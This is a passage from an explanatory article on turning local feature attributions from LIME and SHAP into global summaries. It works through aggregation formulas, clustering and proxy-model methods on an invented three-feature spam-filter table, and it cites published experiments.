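# Evaluating Global Summaries of Local Feature Attributions: Importance, Label Agreement and Usefulness

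## From explaining one prediction to describing a model

Feature attribution methods explain the output of a machine learning model that takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a number. For example, a spam filter takes the words of an email and returns a score, and the email goes to the junk folder if the score is high enough. An attribution method divides that score among the words, giving each one a signed number, its attribution, for how far it pushed the score up or down from some starting point. Together, the attributions for one email make up a local explanation.

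A local explanation covers only one prediction, but many people who use these methods want to understand the model as a whole. They compute local explanations for hundreds or thousands of inputs and condense them into a global summary, most often by averaging the absolute values of each feature's attributions. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, one of the two methods described below, and distinguished between deciding whether to act on a single prediction and deciding whether to deploy the model. People usually base deployment decisions on accuracy on held-out data, but real-world data often differ from the test data, so they proposed that people also inspect a set of explained examples.

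### Baseline, sign and additivity

We write $\phi_{ij}$ for the attribution of feature $j$ in sample $i$. It is positive if the feature raised the model's output and negative if the feature lowered it. For a classifier, the output is the score of one class, so a word with an attribution of +0.3 for "spam" counts against "not spam". The sign alone does not show whether the prediction was correct.

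A feature raises or lowers the output relative to a baseline, which is the output when the model has no information about the features. The model does not determine this baseline, so it has to be chosen. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists an all-zeros input, the average input and a sample from the training data among the common choices.

Additivity is the property that the attributions account for the whole distance between baseline and output:

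$$f(x_i) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_{ij}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for sample $i$ and $\phi_0$ is the baseline. Additivity is also called local accuracy, completeness or efficiency. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce explanations of the form $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j z_j$, where $z_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The methods differ in how they compute the $\phi_j$, and some satisfy additivity only approximately.

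### How LIME arrives at its scores

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the model, in the neighbourhood of one input, with a linear model that a person can read. For an email it goes as follows. LIME makes a large number of altered copies of the email, each with a random subset of the words deleted, and runs the filter on every copy. Each copy $z$ gets a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance from the original email $x$ and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. LIME then looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

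$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which words survived in the copy. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. All of this needs only the ability to run the model, so LIME works on any classifier.

To keep the explanation short, the user sets a limit of $K$ words. LIME picks those $K$ words with the lasso, a regression that shrinks most coefficients to zero, and then refits the weights using only those words. A zero from LIME can therefore mean that a word had no effect, or only that it was not among the $K$ selected.

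The linear model approximates the original model near one input, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. A feature that matters across the data may not matter near this input, and vice versa. Lundberg and Lee add that LIME's weighting and complexity limit are chosen heuristically, so the scores need not add up to the model's output.

### How a Shapley value divides the credit

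SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the method of Lundberg and Lee, borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. The features are the players, and the winnings $v(S)$ are the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Put the features in some order and reveal them one at a time. The change in output when feature $j$ joins is its marginal contribution in that order. The Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders:

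$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$ in a random order. Additivity follows because the changes in any one order sum to the difference between the full output and the baseline, so their averages do too.

An example from Sarpong and Commey shows that attributions depend on the baseline input. The model multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and the prediction to explain is its output of 1 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), revealing either feature first changes nothing and revealing the other then adds 1, so each feature gets ½ on average over the two orders. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature already has its value of 1, so revealing it changes nothing in either order and the second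 feature gets all the credit. Neither set of attributions is an error, because they compare the same prediction with different baselines.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations of the additive form, only Shapley values have three properties: additivity, zero attribution for absent features, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. The theorem does not specify $v$. SHAP defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known features. A common alternative fills in the absent features from reference data without regard to the known ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree in general only when the features are independent.

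The other difficulty is computation time, since $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values once its limit on complexity is removed. In practice, one runs this regression on a sample of the subsets. For models built from decision trees, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, gave an algorithm that computes the values exactly in polynomial time. They estimated that without it, precise values for their kidney disease data would have taken almost two days of processor time. This speed helped greatly in making it practical to explain every row of a dataset and then look for what the explanations have in common.

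### The attribution matrix

The attribution matrix contains all the local explanations, with one row per sample and one column per feature. Each row explains one prediction, and each column holds one feature's attributions across all samples. A global summary is any statement computed from this matrix, usually one number per column. Real matrices are too big to read. For example, one dataset used by Lundberg and colleagues has 14,407 people and 79 features, which makes more than 1.1 million attributions.

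Any way of combining rows assumes something about how they relate, but the entries of a column may not be comparable, because the method produced each row separately to explain one prediction. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) points out that the size of a LIME attribution depends on how many features share the explanation and on the output they must add up to. A score of 0.2 may be the largest in a long email and the smallest in a short one. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023), whose examples include a ranking of words for spam detection, raises the same concern that a local attribution is designed for a single decision.

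The following invented matrix is small enough to check by hand. A spam filter has three features, A, B and C. It adds their contributions to a baseline of 0 and predicts spam (+) if the sum is positive and legitimate mail (−) otherwise. Removing a feature removes its contribution and changes nothing else.

| Sample | True label | A | B | C | Sum | Prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
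| 1 | + | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | + | yes |
| 2 | + | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | − | no |
| 3 | − | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | + | no |
| 4 | − | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.7 | − | yes |
| 5 | + | 0.2 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 2.1 | + | yes |
| 6 | − | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | + | no |

The filter is a plain sum, so a feature's marginal contribution is the same whatever order the features are added in, and the table's entries are exact Shapley values. They contain no sampling noise, and it is clear what it means for a feature to be absent. Because the attributions are correct, if a summary of this table misleads someone, the fault is in the summary.

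The rows are easy to read, but the columns are harder. In sample 2, A pushes the prediction towards spam by 0.2, C pushes it the other way by 0.5, and the filter lets a spam email through. In sample 5, B outweighs the other features. Whether B or C matters more across all six emails depends on what one wants to know, because C moves every prediction by 0.5, sometimes up and sometimes down, while B has a large effect in sample 5 and none in the others.

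### Four questions about a model

People who ask for a global summary may want to know what the model relies on, which features they can drop, whether the model relies on the right things, or whether somebody can act on the summary. A summary that answers one of these questions may not help with the others.

What a model relies on doesn't depend on the true labels, since a filter that misclassifies half its mail still relies on something. An explanation of that reliance should be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In its example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend is worse off with a convincing but false explanation than with one that looks wrong.

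Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a complex model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes this as an open validation problem. Researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Faithfulness can be checked more directly on simple models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so that the right answer was known, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to models simple enough to read without it, but weaker evidence that it is faithful to complex ones.

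Deciding which features to drop depends on how a new model trained without them would perform. Suppose two words always appear together in spam and the filter uses only one of them. The filter relies on that word, but a new filter trained without it could use the other and perform just as well. Accuracy usually matters in this decision too, so the scores must take the true labels into account. SAGE (Shapley Additive Global ExplanationS), which Sarpong and Commey include as a borderline case in their survey, does this by applying Shapley's rule to the model's average error instead of its output. Even so, Sarpong and Commey warn against using such scores to select features, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen which show that the Shapley properties do not guarantee a good choice.

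Judging whether a model relies on the right features takes knowledge from outside the model, and sometimes from outside the dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME showed that it was using message-header words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words reached 69.0% on the web pages, though it was less accurate on the newsgroup posts (88.6%). The explanation can be perfectly faithful to the classifier, so checking its faithfulness would not have revealed the problem. Nor would the true labels, since "Posting" predicts the label very well on these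 posts. Recognizing the problem required a person who knew that headers have nothing to do with religion.

The last question is whether the summary is useful, meaning that a person or procedure performs a stated task better with it than without it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) formally define the value of an explanation in terms of the task. The task consists of the available actions, the unknown state of the world, how likely each state is beforehand, and a score for every combination of action and state. In their example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy that finds none scores 0, and no biopsy scores something in between. They define the behavioural value of an explanation as the causal effect of giving it to the people who decide.

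They also prove that an explanation computed from a case's features and the model's prediction has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it contains no new information about the case. If explanations help people, it is because people don't extract all the information in the features and prediction on their own. Whether explanations do help is an empirical question, and the evidence is not encouraging. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

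Most of that evidence concerns decisions about single cases. A global summary is better suited to other decisions, such as whether to deploy the filter or which data to stop collecting. Here too, "useful" has no definite meaning until someone names the decision and the score. Even a faithful summary may not be useful, because it may contain only what an engineer already knew.

### "Importance" and "trust"

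Different authors use "importance" for different quantities, which contributes to the confusion in this literature. Lundberg and Lee call a feature's score for a single prediction its importance. For Ribeiro and colleagues, a word's global importance adds up over all the documents it helps to explain, which favors common words. *NormLime* (2019) averages importance only over the local explanations that use the feature, which removes much of that advantage. In SAGE, importance is a feature's share of the model's predictive performance. A claim that a feature is "the most important" therefore needs to state the formula used.

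The meaning of "trust" varies even within one paper. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' simulations, a prediction counts as trustworthy if it stays the same after the removal of features that the experimenters had marked as untrustworthy. In another experiment, trusting the right model means picking whichever of two classifiers does better on new data. In a third, trust is what people report. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, and three did afterwards. Less trust was the better outcome here, so a rise in reported trust is not by itself evidence that an explanation has helped. The same students answered both times, and no comparison group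 looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

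## Ways to turn many attributions into one number per feature

Many formulas can reduce a column of the attribution matrix to one number. On the spam filter's table, some rank B as more important than C, and others rank C as more important than B. In that table, A's attribution is 0.2 or −0.2 in every sample and C's is 0.5 or −0.5, while B's is 2.4 in sample 5 and 0 elsewhere. Below, $n$ is the number of samples.

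### Averages with and without the sign

The signed mean is the plain average of the column:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi_{ij}$$

The signed mean is 0.4 for B. It is 0 for A and C because their positive and negative entries cancel, even though C moves every prediction by 0.5. The signed mean therefore gives less importance to a feature that pushes both ways than to one that always pushes the same way, which is sometimes what people want. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026), which uses attributions to decide which parts of a dataset to keep, takes the absolute value of the signed mean to play down features with mixed signs.

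As a general measure of importance, however, the signed mean has a worse problem than cancellation in a few columns. Averaging the additivity equation over all samples gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(x_i) - \phi_0 = \sum_j m_j$$

Both sides are 0.4 in the spam table. If the baseline is instead the model's average output over the same samples, a common choice with SHAP, the left side is 0, so the signed means of all the features must sum to 0, whatever the model relies on. For a linear model $\sum_j w_j x_j$ with the average input as baseline, the attributions are $w_j(x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)$, and the signed mean of every feature is exactly 0.

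Mean absolute attribution avoids this by dropping the signs before averaging:

$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\phi_{ij}|$$

It ranks C first (0.5), then B (0.4), then A (0.2). This is the default order in the SHAP software, and according to *$\phi$-Table* (2025) such rankings are still the common way to report SHAP results for a whole model. The ranking assumes that attributions from different rows are on the same scale, and that a large effect on a few samples matters as much as a small effect on many. One attribution of size 2.4, for example, counts as much as six of size 0.4. The documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot* warns that the order emphasizes broad average impact over rare but large effects.

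LIME's global importance score looks different:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |\phi_{ij}|}$$

For the spam filter, LIME's score is 1.73 for C, 1.55 for B and 1.10 for A. This is the same order that mean absolute attribution gives, and the two orders always match. The sum under the root is $n\Phi_j$, so $I_j = \sqrt{n\Phi_j}$. Since $n$ is the same for every feature and the square root is increasing, $I_j > I_k$ exactly when $\Phi_j > \Phi_k$. Any finding about LIME's order therefore also applies to mean absolute attribution on the same matrix. One such finding comes from van der Linden and colleagues, who found in a removal experiment that LIME's order was only slightly better than a random one.

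They trace the problem to two assumptions behind the formula. The first is that features with higher attributions affect predictions more, even across different samples. The second is that features that occur more often affect predictions more. They keep the first assumption in their own formulas and try to relax the second.

### Correcting for how often a feature occurs

Their simplest alternative divides by the number of non-zero attributions instead of the number of samples:

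$$I^{\text{avg}}_j = \frac{\sum_i |\phi_{ij}|}{|\{i : \phi_{ij} \neq 0\}|}$$

B now comes first with 2.4, ahead of C (0.5) and A (0.2). If $r_j$ is the share of samples in which feature $j$ has a non-zero attribution, then $\Phi_j = r_j \, I^{\text{avg}}_j$. For B this is ⅙ × 2.4 = 0.4. The two scores differ only in whether they count frequency, so reporting both $r_j$ and $I^{\text{avg}}_j$ lets readers compute $\Phi_j$.

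LIME selects at most $K$ words per email, so the formula averages only over the emails in which LIME selected the word and ignores those that contain it but where other words mattered more. *NormLime* averages in the same way, but weights each explanation by the feature's relative importance within it. A score then counts for more where the feature dominates its explanation, which partly addresses the problem of comparing rows.

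Averaging over occurrences assumes that a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs. If a word matters a great deal in posts about hockey but hardly at all in other posts, the other posts lower its average. One remedy is to compute each score separately for each class the model predicts. In the spam table, the filter predicts spam for samples 1, 3, 5 and 6. Over those four emails, the mean absolute attribution is 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, so B ranks first. Over the two emails predicted to be legitimate, B scores 0.

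Van der Linden and colleagues' third formula, the homogeneity-weighted importance, rewards features whose attributions are concentrated in one predicted class. For feature $j$ and class $c$, let $S_c$ be the samples that the model assigns to $c$, and let

$$p_{cj} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S_c} |\phi_{ij}|}}{\sum_{c'} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S_{c'}} |\phi_{ij}|}}$$

These shares add up to 1 over the classes. Their Shannon entropy, $H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj} \log p_{cj}$, is 0 if all of the feature's attributions fall in one class and highest if they are spread evenly. The final score scales LIME's importance down as the entropy rises:

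$$I^{H}_j = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j$$

Here $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropy of any feature. Multiplying by $I_j$ is necessary because a word that occurs only once always has zero entropy and would otherwise look perfectly informative.

For B, all the attribution falls in predicted spam, so the entropy is 0 and the score stays at 1.55. For A, the sums are 0.8 in predicted spam and 0.4 in predicted legitimate mail, which gives shares of 0.59 and 0.41 and an entropy of 0.68 (using natural logarithms). C has sums of 2.0 and 1.0, which give the same shares and entropy. This is the highest entropy among the features, so A and C both score 0. The score is odd for C, because the sign of its attribution matches the filter's prediction in five of the six emails.

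There are two reasons for it. First, the formula gives 0 to whichever feature has the highest entropy, which matters little with a vocabulary of thousands of words but a lot with three features. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *CohEx* on data with two features. Second, the formula uses absolute values throughout. The entropy therefore measures where the attributions are large, whichever way they point, although van der Linden and colleagues describe low entropy as meaning that most attributions point to one class. A word that pushed every email towards spam by 0.2 would get the same entropy as A.

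### Extremes, percentiles and votes

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, compare mean absolute attribution with three other summaries of the same SHAP values.

The range is the highest attribution in the column minus the lowest, with signs kept. A feature with a large range strongly influences at least one sample, but the range doesn't show how many. In a model that adds up its features, changing the baseline shifts each column by a constant. This doesn't change the range, but it can change the mean absolute attribution a lot. For example, if the baseline for the spam filter were an email containing B, the B column would contain −2.4 five times and 0 once. Its range would still be 2.4, but its mean absolute attribution would rise from 0.4 to 2.0.

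The typical range is the 95th percentile of a feature's attributions minus the 5th. It ignores the most extreme samples, so it picks out features that matter for a sizable group of samples. If three out of a hundred emails contained B, the typical range of B would be 0.

The frequency in the top three is the share of samples in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute attributions. Because it uses only the order of the absolute attributions within each sample, it is the only one of the four summaries that does not need attributions from different samples to be on the same scale. Okeson and colleagues acknowledge that the percentiles and the number of top features counted are arbitrary choices.

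The spam filter has only three features, so every feature would be in the top three. The table below therefore uses the top one and the top two.

| Summary | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | B, then A and C tied |
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | C, B, A |
| LIME's square-root score | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.73 | C, B, A |
| Average over non-zero attributions | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | B, C, A |
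| Homogeneity-weighted importance | 0 | 1.55 | 0 | B, then A and C tied |
| Range | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 | B, C, A |
| 5th-to-95th-percentile range | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | B, C, A |
| Frequency as the top feature | 0% | 17% | 83% | C, B, A |
| Frequency in the top two | 83% | 17% | 100% | C, A, B |

The percentile figures use linear interpolation, and six samples are too few for them. The last two rows show how much the number of votes per email can matter. A never has the largest attribution, but it has the second largest in every email without B, so it moves from last place to second when each email gets two votes instead of one.

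The same kinds of disagreement occur with real data. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranks eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people have extremely high capital losses. Those extreme values could be a data error, but a developer who saw only the usual ranking by mean absolute attribution would have little reason to look at capital loss.

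Capital gain ranks third by mean absolute attribution, with a score of 0.73, but it is among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week has a much lower score, 0.43, but is in the top three for 34%. Which feature is more important depends on whether importance means the average size of the attribution or the number of people for whom the feature is in the top three.

Their second model predicts the risk of death from NHANES, a US health survey. Red and white blood cell counts both have a large range, but only the white cell count also ranks highly by typical range. This suggests that the white cell count matters for a substantial group of people, while the range of the red cell count may come from a few outliers.

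Some of these alternatives take one line of code. The documentation for SHAP's *heatmap plot* shows how to sort features by their maximum absolute attribution, which would put B first in the spam table.

### Why frequent words rise to the top

In text, a few words occur in nearly every document and most occur in very few, so a formula that sums over documents can rank a common word above a rarer one with much larger attributions. Suppose "the" appears in 1,000 emails with an absolute attribution of 0.01 in each, and "refund" appears in 20 emails with 0.3 in each. The totals are 10 and 6, so both mean absolute attribution and LIME's score rank "the" higher.

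The small attributions of "the" may be entirely estimation error, since LIME and most versions of SHAP work from random samples. If the errors are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation σ, their signed mean shrinks towards 0 as documents are added. Their mean absolute value instead settles at about 0.8σ, so noise alone gives the word a positive importance score however many documents are used.

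*DocXEval* (2026) examines a model that classifies scanned documents and extracts information from them. For each document it takes the 1% of words with the largest attributions, and counts how often each word makes this list across the dataset. Stop words such as "the" and "of" dominated the attributions across all the datasets, although "TOTAL" and "SUBTOTAL" were also prominent on a dataset of receipts. Counting votes still favors frequent words, because they have more chances to make the list. The paper suggests that frequency is largely responsible for the result, but allows that some stop words may help the model, for example by marking where one item ends and the next begins.

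Dividing by the number of occurrences overcorrects. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* shows this with anchors, a yes-or-no kind of local explanation. A word in a document is an anchor if the classifier keeps its prediction with high probability when an algorithm randomly replaces other words but leaves this one in place. For each word $w$, let $A^+$ be the number of times it occurs as an anchor and $A^-$ the number of times it occurs without being one. LIME's score becomes $\sqrt{A^+}$, and the average over occurrences becomes $A^+/(A^+ + A^-)$, so a word that occurs only once gets the highest possible average, 1, if that occurrence is an anchor.

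On Amazon toy reviews that a classifier had labelled as not spam, the square-root score ranked "not", "but", "it", "the" and "disappointment" highest, while the average ranked "narrower", "tipping", "expanding", "mouths" and "stains" highest.

The paper's alternative treats the anchors as a mixture of signal and mistakes. It assumes that an anchor is genuine with probability α, in which case the word comes from an unknown distribution $q$ of influential words. Otherwise the word comes from the distribution $p$ of ordinary, non-anchor words. If $a_w$ is the word's share of all anchor occurrences and $b_w$ its share of all non-anchor occurrences, this means $a_w = \alpha q_w + (1-\alpha) b_w$. Solving for $q$ gives the score:

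$$q_w = \frac{a_w - (1-\alpha)\, b_w}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the score is $2a_w - b_w$. If "the" made up 3% of anchors and 5% of other words, it would score 1%. If "broke" made up 2% of anchors and 0.1% of other words, it would score 3.9% and rank above "the". The formula can give negative values, which the researchers remove by smoothing the scores without changing their order.

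On the toy reviews, the top words were now "not", "but", "disappointment", "broke" and "small". To check that such words matter to the classifier, the researchers wrote short sentences containing them and appended each sentence to all the reviews of the opposite class. Adding "It is just a small item" lowered accuracy by 60%, compared with 8% when "usual" replaced "small". This is good evidence that the words affect the model, but weaker evidence for the formula, because the researchers did not run a similar test on words from the other rankings, and the square-root score did about as well as the new score in a removal test. Homogeneity weighting also did about as well, but most words were anchors for at most one class, so they had very low entropy and the weighting could do little to separate them.

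Other researchers set the correction by hand. *TopEx* (2023) multiplies each word's summed absolute Shapley values by an adjustable weight that can keep, reduce or remove the effect of frequency. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) uses cut-offs. It keeps only the top-scoring words in each document that the model correctly assigned to the class, then drops words that occur in few documents or do not consistently reappear when the model is retrained on different splits of the data.

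Deleting a fixed list of stop words is even simpler, but such lists often include "not", which ranked first for the toy reviews under both the square-root and the mixture scores. That high rank may well be justified in negative reviews.

### Summaries that keep several explanations

All of these formulas give each feature one number for the whole dataset, or at best one per class. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gives an idea of what this loses. The paper scores features extracted from a language model with a sparse autoencoder, then compares the scores with the effects of switching those features off. Over 100 sentences, SHAP values computed for each sentence matched the effects better than their global average did. When the comparison included only features active in the sentence, the advantage in ranking features by importance disappeared,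 but the advantage in predicting the direction of the effect remained. So much of what the average misses about importance is which features are present, but knowing that isn't enough to recover the direction of their effects.

One way to keep more is to show a few complete rows. LIME does this with a procedure called submodular pick. It looks for a small set of samples $S$ that maximizes the total importance of the features appearing in at least one of them:

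$$c(S) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}[\exists\, i \in S : |\phi_{ij}| > 0]\; I_j$$

The procedure adds one sample at a time, always taking the one that raises this total most. The square root in LIME's score can change which sample that is. Suppose one document covers a word with a summed attribution of 9, and another covers two words with 4 each. The second document adds more to the total with the square root (4 against 3), whereas the first would add more without it (9 against 8).

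On the spam table, the procedure picks sample 5, the only email that contains all three features. After that, no other email adds anything. The reader sees how the features combine in one email, but the result doesn't show that this email is the least typical of the six.

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, designed Global Attribution Mapping to supply the missing proportions. It groups similar attributions and reports one example per group along with the group's size. First it divides the absolute attributions in each row by their total, so that each row becomes a set of shares. Then it measures how far apart two rows are by comparing their rankings of the features. In one version, the distance between rows $\sigma$ and $\pi$ is

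$$\sum_j \sigma_w(j)\,\pi_w(j)\,\bigl(\sigma(j) - \pi(j)\bigr)^2$$

where $\sigma(j)$ is the rank of feature $j$ and $\sigma_w(j)$ its share. Finally, a clustering algorithm called K-medoids finds $K$ rows that are as close as possible to the members of their groups.

They tested this on artificial data with two features, A and B (unrelated to the spam filter's). Only A predicted the class in half the samples, and only B did in the other half. The method found a group of 953 samples in which A had a share of 0.93 and a group of 1,047 in which B had a share of 0.95. Averaging over all samples would give each feature a share of roughly one half, which describes none of them. When the researchers made A the predictive feature in 75% of samples, the two groups contained 72% and 28% of the samples.

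These figures come from LIME attributions. With Integrated Gradients, which needs an explicit baseline input, the balanced dataset split into groups of 610 and 1,390 samples, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that the sizes varied greatly with the baseline. The size of a group therefore depends partly on the attribution method.

On the spam table, Global Attribution Mapping with two groups separates sample 5, where B has 77% of the total, from the other five emails, where C has 71% and A has 29%. The grouping therefore shows that B dominates, but only in one email. This result depends on the distance measure. The method's other measure, based on Kendall's tau, adds a penalty for each pair of features that two rows rank in opposite orders, multiplied by the shares of both features in both rows. Since B has a share of 0 outside sample 5, every penalty involving B is 0, and the distance between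 sample 5 and any other email is also 0.

Dropping the signs also merges emails in which A and C have attributions of the same sign with emails in which their signs are opposite. Clustering the signed attributions avoids this. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) clusters signed SHAP values from simulated data and finds two subgroups within a single class. In one subgroup, the SHAP values are positive for one feature and negative for another, and in the second subgroup these signs are reversed. However, keeping the signs produces more groups. The six spam emails have five different rows of signed attributions, so keeping all the signs would hardly shorten the table.

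Clustering also requires choosing the number of groups. *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026) clusters the SHAP values of 20,000 US census tracts to find out why a model predicts low broadband adoption in some of them. Two groups scored higher than three on a standard measure of how well clusters separate (0.40 against 0.35). But the two groups only distinguished rural tracts from the rest, so the researchers chose three, which they call a pragmatic, exploratory choice.

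Clusters of attributions can be hard to describe, because samples with similar attributions may have little else in common. Meng and colleagues want groups that also occupy distinct regions of the data, and they call these groups cohorts. In their example, a model predicts disease from age and family history. Age matters more on average, but both features matter for young patients with a strong family history, only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with a weaker one, and neither matters for older patients.

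They argue that averaging existing attributions within a cohort is not enough. SHAP compares each sample with background data, and LIME runs the model on altered copies of the sample, some of which fall outside the cohort. Two models that behave identically for every patient in a cohort can therefore get different explanations for that cohort because they behave differently outside it. Their method, CohEx, recomputes the attributions using only the cohort's data, then redraws the cohorts, and repeats both steps until the grouping stops improving.

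To test this, they altered models at random outside a cohort and measured how much the cohort's explanation changed. On bicycle rental data, the change was 0.50 for CohEx and between 2.5 and 3.6 for the alternatives. CohEx drew cohorts less consistently than a method based on decision trees. It scored 44%, and the tree method scored 100%, on a scale where 100% means that repeated runs produce identical groups.

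Recomputing also changes what an attribution means, because the cohort becomes the baseline. If old age raises the prediction equally for every older patient, age will score close to 0 in that cohort, even though it is why the whole group has high predictions. If sample 5 of the spam table were a cohort by itself, it would be the only background data, and all three of its attributions would be 0.

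Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, keep a few small models instead of a few rows. LIME's linear model $g_i$ for one sample, for example, can also make predictions for other samples. Their procedure generates several hundred such models and selects a small "proxy set" $S$. One criterion is coverage, the share of samples for which at least one model in the set comes within an error tolerance ε of the original model's output:

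$$C(S, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{\,j : \min_{i \in S} \ell\bigl(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\bigr) \le \varepsilon \bigr\}\Bigr|$$

Here $\ell$ is the size of the error. A second criterion is the average error when each sample uses the best model in the set, and a third combines the two. The procedure adds one model at a time, which guarantees at least 63% of the best coverage achievable with a set of the same size.

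The researchers ran it on twelve datasets. In the cases they highlight, five local models reproduced the original model's outputs on new data about as well as 500 did, and sometimes better. On artificial data with four clusters, each with its own linear rule, the selected models closely matched the four rules. Results were more mixed on the Adult data, where a single linear model for the whole dataset had a lower average error on new data than the full collection of local models, but came within the tolerance for only about 60% of people.

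An average of attributions makes no predictions, so nobody can check it against the model's outputs in this way. A proxy set can also show that different attributions come from the same rule. If A and C are coded as +1 or −1 and B as 1 or 0, the formula 0.2A + 2.4B + 0.5C reproduces the spam filter's output for all six emails. One linear model is therefore enough, although Global Attribution Mapping puts sample 5 in its own group. That email differs from the others because it contains B, but the filter applies the same rule to it.

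The procedure needs a rule for choosing which of the selected models to apply to a new sample. Seppäläinen and colleagues use the model assigned to the nearest training sample, which they admit has obvious limitations. The procedure also requires local explanations that work as predictive models, so it can't be run from a stored matrix of attributions alone.

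## What mean absolute attribution shows and where it misleads

Mean absolute attribution, $\Phi_j$, is in the units of the model's output. If a model predicts how many minutes an operation will take and the patient's age has a mean absolute attribution of 4, then age moves the prediction by 4 minutes on average. This lets us compare features with very different scales, such as age and blood pressure.

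The score's meaning is clearest for additive models, which sum one function per feature, $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$. With the average output as the baseline, the SHAP value of feature $j$ in sample $i$ is $g_j(x_{ij})$ minus the average of $g_j$ over the data. Replacing the feature's contribution with its average changes the prediction by this amount, so $\Phi_j$ is the average size of the change in output from removing the feature. For a linear model, it equals $|w_j|$ times the feature's average distance from its mean. A feature with a large coefficient can therefore score low if it hardly varies.

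The score is also quick to compute, taking one pass through the matrix once the attributions exist. Opposite signs do not cancel, as they do in the signed mean. The formula contains no labels, so an engineer can compute the score for this morning's emails before anyone has checked which were spam. Jullum and Redelmeier (2022), in *Global model-agnostic explanation methods*, therefore class it with the methods that measure changes in the model's output rather than its error.

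Additivity also means that the average distance between prediction and baseline cannot exceed the sum of the scores. For the spam filter, the average distance is 0.73 and the scores sum to 1.1.

People also use the score to choose which features to drop, judge which features make a model accurate, and describe typical cases, but it is less reliable for these purposes.

### Dropping features with small values

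In an additive model, dropping a feature with a small score hardly changes the outputs on average. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) asked whether such features are safe to discard in models in general. They call a feature safe to discard over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that differ only in that feature get the same output. They showed that a feature can fail this test even if its SHAP value is 0 at every point in the data.

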